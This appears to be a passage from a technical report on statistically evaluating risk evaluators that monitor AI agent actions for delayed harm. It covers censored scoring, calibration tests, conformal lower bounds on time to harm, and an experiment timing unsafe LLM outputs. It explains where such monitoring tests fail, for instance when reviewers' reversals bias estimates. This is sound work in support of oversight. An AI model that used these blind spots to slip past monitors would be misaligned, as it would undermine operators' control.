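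One recommendation is to use at least 50 to 100 test cases for the integrated score and to end the integral at the 80th or 90th percentile of the observed times. For rare harm, that is far too few cases. If 1% of actions cause harm, a sample of 100 actions contains one harmful action on average, and more than a third of such samples contain none.

An operator who blocks actions based on their 30-day risk needs a score for that horizon as well as for the whole curve, because the evaluator with the best curve overall can be worse than another at day 30. Reporting the censored log score together with the weighted Brier score at the decision horizon meets both needs, provided there are enough harms for the Brier score to be informative.

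### Fixing the rules before the outcomes arrive

An operator who can choose the horizon after seeing the scores can usually find one at which a favoured evaluator scores best. Operators should therefore set the horizon in advance. They should also set it in days, because using a percentile of the observed times in the records being scored fixes the share of records that end by the horizon, whatever the true risk is, and this can distort the result. With ten cases per test set, Zobolas and colleagues found that the Brier score at the 10th percentile favoured wrong forecasts in 44.6% of simulations, although their formula predicts almost no bias that early.

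The closing date also needs to be set in advance, or the operator could wait for a week with few harms and close then. It should fall some time before the analyst calculates the scores, so that recent harms have time to come to light. Otherwise the analyst would count some harmful actions as harmless.

Every evaluator has to use the same model for G. Jonkers and colleagues recommend estimating it on separate data, or dividing the records into parts and scoring each part with a G fitted on the others. If observation ends only because of the closing date, no model is needed because G can be calculated directly from the dates of the actions. If reviewers also revert actions and the score is for the risk without reversals, the estimate of G has to include the features that guided the reviewers.

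Scores published before all outcomes are known are provisional, and more so when a larger share of actions is still open before the horizon. For the 10,000 actions in the first example, a report might give a 30-day Brier score of 0.090 for the 10% forecast, with 47% of actions still open. Without the assumption of independent censoring, the final score could be anywhere from 0.071, if none of the open actions causes harm by day 30, to 0.450, if all of them do. Fifteen days later every action will have reached the horizon, and the operator can replace the provisional score with an unweighted one for the same actions. A large difference between the two scores would suggest that the younger actions differed from the older ones, or that the estimate of G was wrong.

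## Testing calibration when many outcomes are open

Blocking every action with a predicted 30-day risk above 5% makes sense only if about 5% of the actions that the evaluator rates at 5% cause harm within 30 days. This agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies is called calibration, and a proper score doesn't measure it separately. *Effective Ways to Build and Evaluate Individual Survival Distributions* (Haider, Hoehn and colleagues, 2018) splits the Brier score into a calibration part and a part that improves when the model separates cases that have the event from those that don't.

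An evaluator that separates risky actions from safe ones can therefore score well even when its probabilities are wrong. If half the actions carry no risk and half carry a 20% risk, an evaluator that predicts 10% for all of them is calibrated and has an expected Brier score of 0.090. An evaluator that predicts 5% for the safe half and 30% for the risky half gets a better score, 0.086, although both probabilities are wrong. Researchers seldom check calibration. *Good Rankings, Wrong Probabilities* (2026) cites a survey of survival studies from 2023 to 2025, in which calibration measures appeared about a tenth as often as concordance measures.

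An operator with a fixed threshold needs calibration at one horizon, but one who uses the same evaluator at several horizons needs the whole curve F(t) to be calibrated, which requires different tests.

### The grouped test at one horizon

To test an evaluator's 60-day probabilities, the analyst sorts the actions by predicted F(60) and divides them into groups, often ten. The analyst then compares each group's average prediction with a Kaplan–Meier estimate of its risk, which accounts for the open cases. The following example has three groups of 2,000 actions, with observation ending on day 30 for about half the actions in each group.

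| Average prediction | Harms by day 30 | Harms from day 30 to day 60 | Kaplan–Meier estimate | Standard error | Squared gap, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11 of 2,000 | 5 of 995 | 1.05% | 0.28 points | 0.03 |
| 4% | 38 of 2,000 | 20 of 981 | 3.9% | 0.53 points | 0.04 |
| 10% | 130 of 2,000 | 65 of 935 | 13.0% | 0.93 points | 10.4 |

The last column adds up to the test statistic,

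Σ (K_g − p_g)² / V_g,

where K_g is the Kaplan–Meier estimate of F(τ) in group g, p_g is the average prediction and V_g is the variance of K_g from Greenwood's formula. Demler, Paynter and Cook (2018), in *Reclassification calibration test for censored survival data*, call this the Greenwood–Nam–D'Agostino test. They compare the total with a chi-squared distribution that has one degree of freedom fewer than there are groups. With three groups, a calibrated evaluator would exceed 6.0 only 5% of the time, so a total of 10.4 is strong evidence of miscalibration. (Three degrees of freedom would suit an evaluator that never saw these records. The limit is then 7.8 and the conclusion is the same.)

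An older version of the test, which Haider and colleagues use, divides by p_g(1 − p_g)/n_g instead, where n_g is the number of actions in the group. This is the variance the estimate would have if all 2,000 outcomes were known. In the example, using it would nearly double the third group's contribution, to 20. When many cases are open, this version can reject good evaluators too often.

In small groups, Greenwood's formula can understate the variance by as much as 25%. Demler and colleagues therefore merge any group that has fewer than five events with a neighbouring one.

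The Grønnesby–Borgan test compares observed and expected counts of harms rather than probabilities. The expected count for a group is the sum of its actions' predicted cumulative hazards H(Y | x), each taken up to the end of that action's record. Suppose every action in a group has a predicted cumulative hazard of 0.01 by day 30 and 0.02 by day 60. If 500 actions have 30 days of records and 500 have 60 days, the expected count is 5 + 10 = 15. A software manual on RDocumentation gives a formula that divides the gap between observed and expected counts by the square root of the expected count. With 24 observed harms, the result is 9/√15, or 2.3 standard errors. The test makes full use of short records, but it doesn't check calibration at a particular horizon, because predicting too few harms in the first month can cancel out predicting too many in the second.

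### Errors that groups cannot show

Suppose an evaluator ignores whether an action can delete files and predicts a 2% risk of harm for every action. The true risk is 5% for the quarter of actions that can delete files and 1% for the rest. The average risk is 2%, so the evaluator passes the calibration test no matter how many records the analyst collects.

To detect such errors, Demler and colleagues group cases by the predictions of two models at once, one of which has an additional feature. In their simulations, this test had an 80% chance of detecting the missing feature when its hazard ratio was at least 1.7 to 2.2. An ordinary grouped test detected it 5% of the time, which is no better than its false alarm rate. An operator considering a new evaluator can similarly check the old evaluator's predictions on the actions where the two disagree.

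### Calibration curves and the integrated index

The choice of groups is arbitrary and can change the result. *Graphical calibration curves and the integrated calibration index (ICI) for survival models* (Austin, Harrell and van Klaveren, 2020) replaces the groups with a smooth curve. The method converts each predicted probability p at the horizon to log(−log(1 − p)), the logarithm of the predicted cumulative hazard, and uses it as the only feature in a new Cox regression on the observed records. The regression uses a flexible curve called a spline, so the relationship can be nonlinear. The fitted regression estimates how often the event occurs by the horizon for each predicted probability. A plot of these estimates against the predictions follows the diagonal if the evaluator is calibrated.

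The integrated calibration index (ICI) is the average absolute gap between the predicted probability and the calibration curve over all cases. E50 and E90 are the median and 90th percentile of those gaps. When Austin and colleagues left a curved effect out of a simulated model, the ICI at the median event time was about 0.07, meaning predictions were off by about seven percentage points on average. When they left out an interaction between two features, the model looked well calibrated, for the same reason that the evaluator that ignored file deletion did.

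The Cox version of the curve assumes proportional hazards. Austin and colleagues also tested a more flexible hazard regression without that assumption, and it came closer to the true curve when the model was wrong. Even a perfect evaluator has an ICI above zero, because chance gaps in either direction count as positive. Its ICI falls towards zero only as the number of cases grows.

When harm is rare, the average calibration error can be small despite large errors on the actions that matter most. Suppose an evaluator correctly assigns a 0.1% risk to 9,900 actions, but assigns 5% to another 100 whose true risk is 20%. The ICI is only 0.15 percentage points and E90 is zero, yet the evaluator predicts about 15 harms when the true expected number is about 30. Analysts should therefore examine the calibration curve, especially near the threshold for blocking actions.

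Another way to draw the curve replaces each unknown outcome with a pseudo-value. *Using temporal recalibration to improve the calibration of risk prediction models* gives the formula. In the notation used here, the pseudo-value of action i is

n·F(τ) − (n − 1)·F₋ᵢ(τ),

where F(τ) is the Kaplan–Meier estimate from all n actions and F₋ᵢ(τ) is the estimate without action i. For the ten actions from the start of the report, F(60) is 25%. Without one of the three actions whose records end on day 20, it is 25.9%, so that action's pseudo-value is 2.5 − 2.33, or one sixth. This is the one-in-six chance of later harm that the Kaplan–Meier estimate implicitly gave it. The harms on days 10 and 40 get 1.0 and 1.5, and the five actions that went 60 days without harm get −0.1 each. The values look odd individually, but they average 25%. The analyst then smooths them against the predictions. If reversals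 count as competing events, the cumulative incidence estimator takes the place of Kaplan–Meier.

*A Calibration Metric for Risk Scores with Survival Data* (Yadlowsky, Basu and Tian, 2019) recommends reporting a confidence interval for the average calibration error. A p-value depends on both the size of the error and the size of the sample, so a test can reject an evaluator for a trivial error when the log is large, or miss a dangerous error when it is small.

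### D-calibration of the whole curve

D-calibration, which Haider and colleagues introduced, tests calibration at all times together. For each case, the analyst uses that case's own predicted curve to find the predicted survival probability at the time the event occurred, S(T | x). If the curves are right, a tenth of all events should occur while S falls from 1 to 0.9, another tenth while it falls from 0.9 to 0.8, and so on, so the values should be uniform between 0 and 1 whatever the shapes of the curves. In an illustration with four cancer patients, the predicted survival probabilities at death were 84.7%, 59.8%, 30.4% and 12.8%, one in each quarter of the range. With more cases, the analyst counts the values in ten bins of equal width and uses a chi-squared test to check whether the counts are about equal.

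An open case has no observed T, but its event can only come after observation ends, when S is lower. Haider and colleagues therefore spread the case evenly over the values of S between 0 and its value when observation ends. If that value is 0.25, the case adds 0.2 to the bin from 0.2 to 0.3, because a fifth of the range from 0 to 0.25 lies in that bin, and 0.4 to each of the two lower bins.

Passing a D-calibration test is weak evidence that individual predictions are accurate. The Kaplan–Meier curve, which gives every patient the same prediction, passed on all eight of Haider and colleagues' datasets with a p-value of 1.000. An evaluator that gave every action the population curve would also pass, although it couldn't tell a dangerous action from a safe one. *Conformalized Survival Distributions* (2024) describes D-calibration as marginal, meaning it holds on average over all cases but not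 necessarily for each kind of case.

A model can also pass D-calibration while being wrong at a given horizon, because errors in opposite directions cancel. In one of Haider and colleagues' examples, the model gives four patients a 75% chance of surviving to a certain date and another four a 25% chance, but two patients from each group survive. Four of the eight deaths still occur when the patient's predicted survival probability is above 50% and four when it is below, as D-calibration requires. Similarly, a Cox model fitted to real data on one type of brain tumour passed D-calibration but failed the grouped test at all five horizons.

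### Why D-calibration misses rare harm

Suppose an evaluator gives each of 10,000 actions a 1% probability of harm within 90 days, and the operator follows all of them for 90 days. S never falls below 0.99, so every observed harm lands in the top bin. Everything in the other nine bins comes from spreading out the open cases.

If the true risk is 2%, there are 200 harms and 9,800 open cases. Each open case adds 0.09/0.99 to the top bin and 0.1/0.99 to each of the others. The top bin then contains 1,091 cases and the others 990 each, compared with an expected 1,000 per bin. The chi-squared statistic is 9.2, well below the limit of 16.9, and the p-value is about 0.42. The evaluator passes although the true risk is twice what it predicted. The 200 harms are ten standard errors above the expected 100, so a simple comparison of the two counts would reject the evaluator.

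The test fails because it uses the evaluator's own curve to fill in the missing outcomes, then checks whether the filled-in data agree with that curve. Dening and colleagues saw this effect in their benchmark, where D-calibration rejected the neural network DeepHit on 33.8% of datasets with at most 40% censoring, but on only 13.3% of those with at least 80%. Censoring also made models look better calibrated on X-CAL, a version of D-calibration that can serve as a training objective. They conclude that X-CAL can still rank models on the same dataset but that its absolute value is unreliable under heavy censoring.

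D-calibration also has a problem when reversals are competing events. *On the calibration of survival models with competing risks* (2026) points out that it assumes the event eventually happens to everyone. With reversals, the cumulative probability of harm before reversal levels off below 1, so its values at the times of harm can't be uniform between 0 and 1. The paper defines a separate version of D-calibration for competing risks.

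### A-calibration

Simonsen and Waagepetersen (2025), in *A-calibration*, propose a replacement that counts only observed events and lowers the expected counts to allow for censoring. For each record, the analyst calculates u = F(Y | x), the probability of harm that the evaluator had predicted by the end of the record. The expected number of harms with u between a and b is

∫ₐᵇ R(u)/(1 − u) du,

where R(u) is the number of records that extend beyond u. Over the full range, this adds up to the sum of H(Y | x), the expected count in the Grønnesby–Borgan test. A-calibration divides that count according to how far along its predicted curve each action was.

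In the 10,000-action example, u runs from 0 to 0.01. If the harms are spread evenly over ten intervals in that range, each interval contains 20 when about 10 are expected. The test statistic is about 100, far above the limit of 18.3, so A-calibration easily detects the error that D-calibration missed.

Simonsen and Waagepetersen compared the tests on simulated samples of 100 and 1,000 cases. With 20% censoring and 1,000 cases, D-calibration rejected the true model less than 2% of the time instead of the intended 5%, and it was usually worse at detecting wrong models. They also fitted models to data from 2,982 breast cancer patients, 57% of whom were censored. A model that used only the patient's age had an average p-value of 0.019 under A-calibration and 0.341 under D-calibration. Its predictions were also clearly poor on the other measures.

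A-calibration still depends on an arbitrary choice of intervals. When follow-up has a fixed limit, as it does in a log that closes on one date, the analyst must cut off the range of u at the largest observed value. Simonsen and Waagepetersen found that this worked in simulations but have not proved it valid. A-calibration checks for the same uniformity as D-calibration, so a correct population curve passes both tests.

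A simpler check for rare harm is to plot the average of the predicted curves against the Kaplan–Meier curve for the same actions. *Conformalized Survival Distributions* calls this KM calibration. In the example, the plot would show an average prediction of 1% on day 90, against a Kaplan–Meier estimate of 2%.

### How many actions a test needs

No test can reliably find an error if there are too few harms. Suppose an evaluator gives 1,000 actions a 1% risk each and the operator follows all of them to the horizon. The expected number of harms is 10. A two-sided test at the 5% level accepts any count from 4 to 17, because 3 or fewer and 18 or more each have a probability below 2.5%. Because counts are whole numbers, the actual false alarm rate is 2.4%. If the true risk is 2%, twice the evaluator's estimate, the test has about a 70% chance of detecting the error. If the true risk is 1.5%, the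 chance is only a quarter.

Censoring and clustering both make this worse. Suppose there are 1,000 actions, the horizon is 90 days and the hazard is constant, but the operator follows half the actions for only 30 days. The Kaplan–Meier estimate uses all 1,000 actions for the first 30 days but only about 500 for the remaining 60. Its variance at 90 days is about the same as if 600 actions had been followed for the full period.

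When harms cluster, a single cause produces several of them. Suppose the 1,000 actions form 200 sets of five, and in each set either an outage makes all five actions harmful or none of them is harmful. The operator then has 200 independent outcomes, and the expected number of harmful sets is two.

| 1,000 actions with a predicted risk of 1% | Observed risks that the test accepts | Chance of detecting a true risk of 2% |
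|---|---|---|
| All followed to the horizon, independent | 0.4% to 1.7% | 70% |
| Half followed for a third of the time | 0.3% to 1.8% | 54% |
| All followed, harms in sets of five | 0% to 2.5% | 21% |

In the clustered case, even finding no harms in the log would not show that the evaluator overstates the risk. An analyst who ignored the clustering and used the range from 4 to 17 would reject a perfectly calibrated evaluator 28% of the time.

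Smaller errors take far more data to detect. Detecting with 80% probability that the true risk is 1.2% instead of 1% takes about 20,000 independent, fully followed actions. For the same relative error, the required number grows in inverse proportion to the risk, so it takes 10,000 actions to tell 0.1% from 0.2% as reliably as 1,000 can tell 1% from 2%. Dividing the actions into groups leaves fewer harms in each. With 10 expected harms, Demler and colleagues' minimum of five per group typically allows at most two groups.

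### When censoring depends on danger

All these tests require independent censoring. If it fails, a good evaluator can look miscalibrated, and a bad one can pass.

In the earlier example, reviewers flag a tenth of the actions and revert half of the flagged ones at random. The risk without reversals is 2.9%, but the Kaplan–Meier estimate is 2.0%. An evaluator that can't tell flagged actions from the rest and predicts 2.9% for every action is calibrated for the risk without reversals. With 10,000 actions, the test still rejects this evaluator by about six standard errors and passes one that predicts 2.0% for every action.

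The bias can also run the other way. Suppose half of an agent's actions are harmless and the other half have a 4% risk of harm in each of two months. The overall two-month risk is 3.9%. If the operator stops monitoring the harmless half after the first month because nothing about it looks suspicious, the Kaplan–Meier estimate combines a 2% risk in the first month with 4% in the second, giving 5.9%. An evaluator that predicted 3.9% for every action would then seem to understate the risk by a third.

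More data would only increase confidence in the wrong result. Testing the whole curve doesn't help either, since *Position* (2025) warns that D-calibration is not robust to dependent censoring when the analyst handles that censoring with Kaplan–Meier.

Grouping by predicted risk helps if the predictions are based on the same information the reviewers have. In the flag example, an evaluator that predicts 20% for flagged actions and 1% for the others puts them in separate groups. Within each group, the reversals are random, so both Kaplan–Meier estimates are right and the evaluator passes. The test goes wrong only when reviewers act on signs of danger that the predictions don't reflect. The analyst can then use the 1/G weights described earlier, provided the reviewers' reasons are among the recorded features.

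If nobody recorded why actions were reverted, the analyst can use the bounds that require no assumption about those actions. In this example, the bounds are 1.9% and 6.9%. A prediction shows that the evaluator is miscalibrated for the risk without reversals only if it falls outside that range by more than chance would explain.

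## Guaranteed lower bounds on the time to harm

Calibration tests can reject an evaluator, but they don't repair it. Conformal prediction does: it uses held-out cases to adjust a model's output until the output is right for a stated share of new cases, such as 90%, however poor the model is. For delayed harm, the adjusted output is usually a lower predictive bound, a time before which harm will not occur, with a stated probability. If L(x) is the bound for an action with features x and 1 − α is the target, the requirement is

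P(T ≥ L(X)) ≥ 1 − α.

Statisticians call the probability on the left the coverage. A bound can be low because the action is dangerous or because there is little data on similar actions. *Conformalized Survival Analysis* (Candès, Lei and Ren, 2021) argues that a case with a low bound deserves attention whichever reason applies.

### How conformal prediction works

Suppose for now that every action eventually causes harm and the operator always learns when. For each action, a model predicts the time by which the action has a 10% chance of having caused harm. If the model were right, this time would be a lower bound on the time to harm that holds with 90% probability.

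To allow for prediction errors, the operator sets aside 19 actions that the model did not see in training. Each action's score is the predicted time to harm minus the actual time. If the model predicted 30 days and harm came on day 24, the score is 6. If harm came on day 50, the score is −20. The operator subtracts the 18th smallest score from every future prediction. If that score is 6 days, a new action with a prediction of 40 days gets a lower bound of 34 days.

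This works because, if the new action comes from the same source as the 19, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. The score has an 18 in 20 chance of being among the lowest 18, in which case the action's harm comes no more than 6 days before the predicted time. With n held-out actions, the operator uses the score in place (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

The argument doesn't depend on the quality of the model, so even a model that guesses at random gets 90% coverage, though its bounds will be too low to be useful. The 90% is an average over both the possible held-out samples and the new cases, as Mao (2026) explains in *Conformal prediction for censored life history data*.

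### What censoring changes

The operator cannot calculate a score for an action that is still open, but can instead put a lower bound on Y, the length of the record, which is always known. Since Y is never greater than T, the time to harm, a valid lower bound on Y is also valid for T.

But this bound can be far too low. Suppose harm has a constant hazard of 0.001 per day and observation ends at a constant rate of 0.009 per day. The true 90% bound is −log 0.9 / 0.001, or 105 days. Records end at the combined rate of 0.01 per day, so the bound on Y is only 10.5 days. Candès and colleagues prove that any method whose bounds are valid for every distribution with independent censoring must also produce valid bounds on Y, so there is no general way to do better.

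Improving on it therefore requires some knowledge of the censoring. Candès and colleagues assume that C is known for every action, including those that caused harm, as it is when a single closing date ends all observation. Statisticians call this type-I censoring. The method keeps only the held-out actions whose C is at least a cutoff c₀, and replaces T with the smaller of T and c₀, which the operator knows for every action kept. The resulting bound can never exceed the cutoff. With a cutoff of 150 days, about 26% of the actions in the example remain, and the bound can come close to the true 105 days.

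The remaining actions may differ in mix from the original set. For example, if an agent's old version has longer records than its new one, the old version will be over-represented. The method corrects this with the same censoring weights as before, one over the probability that an action with features x has C ≥ c₀. If censoring depends on neither the features nor the time to harm, no weights are needed and the guarantee holds exactly, even in small samples. Otherwise the method is doubly robust, meaning coverage is approximately right if either the model of censoring or the model of time to harm is accurate.

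A single cutoff suits nobody when follow-up differs widely between kinds of action. Gui, Hore and colleagues (2022), in *Conformalized survival analysis with adaptive cutoffs*, instead check each action only up to its own proposed bound. The model supplies a family of candidate bounds q_a(x), where q_a(x) is the time by which it gives an action with features x a probability a of causing harm. For each level a, the operator estimates the miscoverage, the share of actions that cause harm before their bound:

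Σ wᵢ·1{Yᵢ < q_a(xᵢ) ≤ Cᵢ} / Σ wᵢ·1{q_a(xᵢ) ≤ Cᵢ}.

Here 1{…} is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and wᵢ is one over the probability that an action with features xᵢ has C ≥ q_a(xᵢ). The operator then picks the largest a for which the estimate is at most α at a and at every lower level.

Suppose a candidate level gives a bound of 30 days for actions that can delete files and 90 days for the rest.

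| Kind of action | Held out | C at least as long as the bound | Weight | Harm before the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can delete files, 30 days | 1,000 | 500 | 2 | 60 (12%) |
| Cannot delete files, 90 days | 1,000 | 250 | 4 | 20 (8%) |

The weighted miscoverage is (2 × 60 + 4 × 20) / (2 × 500 + 4 × 250), or 10%, so this level passes for a 90% target, even though the bound for actions that can delete files holds only 88% of the time.

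Gui and colleagues also change the form of the guarantee, so that coverage reaches roughly 1 − α with probability 1 − δ over the possible sets of records. A guarantee of average coverage over those sets would not rule out low coverage for the one set an operator has. In one simulation with 2,000 cases per dataset, bounds from an uncorrected Cox model held less than 90% of the time, and those with a fixed cutoff were too cautious. The adaptive bounds were close to the target.

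### When the censoring time is unknown

Type-I methods don't apply to logs where the censoring time of a harmful action is unknown, because the operator can't tell whether that action had long enough follow-up.

*Conformalized Survival Analysis for General Right-Censored Data* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) offers two ways to calibrate the bounds. The "focused" method uses only cases with an observed event and weights each by the inverse of the probability of observing an event, given the case's features. Early events are more likely to be observed than late ones, so this method overestimates how often events occur before the bound, which makes the bound safe but lower than necessary. The "fused" method adds censored cases of the kinds for which the simple bound on Y is less conservative. In six simulated settings with a 90% coverage target, both methods reached the target every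 time, and the fused bounds were generally higher. An uncalibrated neural network fell short in three of the six, as did an earlier conformal method that fills in the missing event times.

The focused method works poorly when harm is rare. If all actions look alike in the data, its 90% lower bound is the time by which a tenth of the recorded harms had occurred, regardless of how many actions were taken.

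*Doubly Robust Conformalized Survival Analysis with Right-Censored Data* (Sesia and Svetnik, 2024) instead fills in the missing censoring times. The method uses a model of censoring to draw a plausible censoring time C for each case that had the event, then proceeds as if censoring were type-I. The result is doubly robust in large samples. Sesia and Svetnik consider exact guarantees in finite samples generally unachievable without strong assumptions. Davidov and colleagues do claim a finite-sample guarantee, but the guaranteed coverage falls by an amount that depends on the error in the estimated weights, which an operator doesn't know.

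*Doubly Robust and Efficient Calibration of Prediction Sets for Censored Time-to-Event Outcomes* (Farina, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Kuchibhotla, 2025) presents another doubly robust method, which also uses the cases whose observation ended too early. According to Mao, the method predicts whether each such case will outlast its bound, given its features and the time it has already gone without the event, and adds this prediction to the weighted estimate. Two recent extensions would be useful for agents. *History-Aware Conformal Prediction Sets for Censored Time-to-Event Outcomes* (2026) aims for coverage among cases that have already gone some time without the event, which an operator needs when updating a bound on day 30. *Conformalized Survival Counterfactuals Prediction for General Right-Censored Data* (Ren, Yan and colleagues, 2026) constructs separate bounds for the same case under different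 treatments, which could represent an action with and without a safeguard.

### Counting responses until an unsafe one

The closest application to AI safety so far measures time in responses rather than days. In *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025) give a language model the same prompt repeatedly, and an automatic judge labels each response safe or unsafe. The time-to-unsafe-sampling T is the position of the first unsafe response in the sequence. An unsafe response is a proxy for harm, since a response can be unsafe without anyone reading it or acting on it.

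If responses to a prompt are independent and each is unsafe with probability p, the first t are all safe with probability (1 − p)^t. With p = 0.1%, the first 105 responses are all safe 90% of the time, so 106 is the largest lower bound on T, the number of the first unsafe response, that holds with 90% probability. In this simple case, T contains the same information as p. But T still makes sense when responses depend on each other, for example when an attacker rewrites a prompt after each failure. The guarantee does not require the responses to one prompt to be independent.

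Censoring arises because sampling costs money. An unsafe response with a probability of one in a million will almost certainly not appear in ten tries. Unlike a doctor or an operator with old logs, the researchers decide when observation ends. Before sampling begins, they set C, the maximum number of responses to sample, for each prompt. C may depend on the prompt but not on the responses, because stopping early on prompts that start to look risky would make censoring depend on T.

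This designed censoring makes the weights known instead of estimated. The miscoverage estimate for n held-out prompts becomes

(1/n) Σ wᵢ·1{Yᵢ < q_a(xᵢ) ≤ Cᵢ},

with wᵢ again one over the probability that Cᵢ ≥ q_a(xᵢ). Since these probabilities are exact, there is no need to divide by the sum of the weights.

### Spending the sampling budget

Drawing every C at random from the same distribution can make the estimate depend heavily on which few prompts happen to get enough responses to check their candidate bounds. Suppose the budget allows 100 responses per prompt on average, and C follows a geometric distribution with that mean. A prompt with a candidate bound of 500 then has a 0.7% chance of getting enough responses, so each prompt that does receives a weight of about 150.

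Davidov and colleagues instead start from the highest level that the final bound is likely to need, such as a = 20% for a 90% target. Let fᵢ be the model's candidate bound for prompt i at that level, cut off at a maximum M. Fewer than fᵢ responses might not be enough to check the bound, and more would be wasted. So each prompt gets either fᵢ responses, with probability πᵢ, or none. The weight is 1/πᵢ, and the design chooses the probabilities that minimise the average weight within the total budget B:

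minimise (1/n) Σ 1/πᵢ, subject to Σ fᵢπᵢ ≤ B.

In the solution, πᵢ is proportional to 1/√fᵢ, capped at 1. Suppose half the prompts need 100 responses and half need 900, and the budget is an average of 200 per prompt. The best design samples every 100-response prompt and a third of the 900-response prompts, for an average weight of 2. A simpler rule, which limits each prompt to 200 expected responses, would sample every 100-response prompt but only two ninths of the 900-response prompts. It would leave a quarter of the budget unused and have an average weight of 2.75.

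The cutoff M limits the largest possible weight, γ, to nM/B, or to 1 if that is greater. This matters for the guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ over the data, the coverage for new prompts is at least

1 − α − √((2γ² + 5)·log(1/δ) / n).

The formula holds for any language model, however accurate its predictions, but the last term can be large. With 20,000 held-out prompts, a 90% target and δ = 5%, the formula guarantees 86.8% coverage if no weight exceeds 1, but only 72.5% if weights can reach 10. These are worst-case figures, and coverage in practice can be much closer to the target.

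### What the experiment found

Davidov and colleagues tested the method on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of 99,442 sentences designed to measure how readily language models produce toxic text. The first half of each sentence was the prompt, and Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model from Meta, completed it. A completion counted as unsafe if a classifier called Detoxify gave it a toxicity score above 0.5. The experiment used about 30 million responses, including 500 for each training prompt. The researchers used a fifth of the prompts for calibration and another fifth for testing.

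| Method | Coverage, with a 90% target | Bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Uncalibrated model | Above the target | Too low |
| Same random budget for every prompt | Below the target, and erratic, at small budgets | Unreliable at small budgets |
| Optimised budget | Close to the target at every budget | Rose with the budget, above the uncalibrated ones |

In a separate simulation, the uncalibrated model's bounds were wrong in the opposite direction and held less than 90% of the time. An operator therefore cannot assume that an uncalibrated model's bounds will be cautious.

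The experiment supports the optimised design, but the evidence is limited. All five repetitions divided the prompts in the same way, so the small spread in their results reflects only the randomness of sampling and budgeting. Coverage for the other two methods is known only within a range, because the researchers stopped at 2,400 responses per test prompt and some of their bounds were higher than that.

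After calibration, computing a bound for a new prompt takes one query to the prediction model and no sampling. A service could use the bound to set usage limits or to apply stricter checks to prompts with low bounds. But Davidov and colleagues warn against assuming 90% coverage for a group selected by its bounds. The guarantee is an average over all prompts, and coverage may be lower for prompts with low bounds, as it was for actions that can delete files in the earlier table. The guarantee also assumes that new prompts come from the same distribution as the old ones, and this assumption fails when users change their habits.

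It also does not correct errors by the classifier that judges the responses. Suppose each prompt's bound has exactly 90% coverage according to the classifier, and responses are independent. If the classifier misses a random half of the rare unsafe responses, their true rate is twice the measured rate, and the true coverage is about 0.9², or 81%. False alarms raise the true coverage above the measured coverage. A classifier that wrongly flags one safe response in a thousand keeps the measured 90% bound at or below 106 responses, however safe the prompt is. Davidov and colleagues had no human labels for comparison, so the size of either effect in their data is unknown.

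### Why rare harm needs a much higher target

These methods can give uninformative bounds when AI actions rarely cause harm. If only 1% of actions ever cause harm, T is infinite for the other 99%, and any time is a valid 90% lower bound. For example, the claim that an action will cause no harm within a century would be correct for at least 99% of actions. The bound is informative about when harm occurs only if the target coverage exceeds the fraction of actions that never cause harm.

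In the earlier example, 3% of actions can cause harm, each with a hazard of 0.0366 per day. The highest valid bound for an action of unknown kind depends on the target as follows.

| Target | Highest valid bound |
|---|---|
| 90% | No limit |
| 97% | No limit |
| 98% | 30 days |
| 99% | 11 days |
| 99.9% | 22 hours |

The 98% lower bound of 30 days is equivalent to a 2% probability of harm by day 30. With a target of 90%, a conformal method applied to real records would return the longest bound that follow-up allows. An operator might think a 60-day bound describes the agent's behavior, when it only reflects the length of the log.

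Higher coverage targets need far more data. With 1,000 fully followed held-out actions, the true miscoverage of a 90% bound typically differs from 10% by about one percentage point, a tenth of the intended miscoverage. The same relative precision for a 99.9% bound takes about 110,000 actions. The worst-case formula for language models requires about 21 million actions to guarantee 99.4% coverage from a 99.5% target, with δ = 5% and no weight above 1.

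A bound fixed in advance is easier to check. If 2,995 actions in a row go 30 days without harm, the operator can be 95% confident that at least 99.9% of such actions will also do so. But an agent with half the permitted risk would pass this test only 22% of the time.

One remedy is to calibrate on risky actions alone. In the example with human reviewers, 20% of flagged actions would cause harm within 90 days if left in place, so a 90% bound for flagged actions gives information about timing. The operator has to fix the flagging rule before looking at the held-out outcomes, and needs enough flagged actions that nobody reverted. Calibrating on all actions would not guarantee 90% coverage for flagged actions, because their bounds could be badly wrong without bringing overall coverage below 90%.

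Another is to ask how soon harm comes in the cases where it occurs. The focused method gives a lower bound on this time if all actions look alike in the data, because it bases the bound only on recorded harms. In the 3% example with long follow-up, the bound would be about three days, which an operator could use to decide how quickly to look for faults. With shorter follow-up, late harms would be missing, so the bound would be lower and therefore still safe if censoring is independent.

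### Records that nobody designed

An operator working from old logs also doesn't know the weights, which were known in the language-model experiment, unless all observation ended on a single closing date. If the weights leave out the reason for a reversal, the guarantee fails and nothing in the data shows it. Of the 1,000 actions with human reviewers, 950 were still in place, and 19 of those caused harm within 90 days. A calibration that ignored the flags would therefore accept 90 days as a 98% bound, but without reversals that bound would hold for about 97.1% of actions.

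Operators could copy part of the experimental design. Before each action, they could draw its monitoring period at random, using recorded probabilities that depend on the action's features. They could also spend more of the monitoring budget where a long bound needs checking. Reviewers would have to leave the action in place for the whole monitoring period, which is acceptable only where the operator can contain the possible harm. Time would limit operators more than money would. Researchers can sample 500 responses in one sitting, but a 90-day follow-up cannot be shortened, and by the end of it the operator may have replaced the agent with a version the bound does not apply to.
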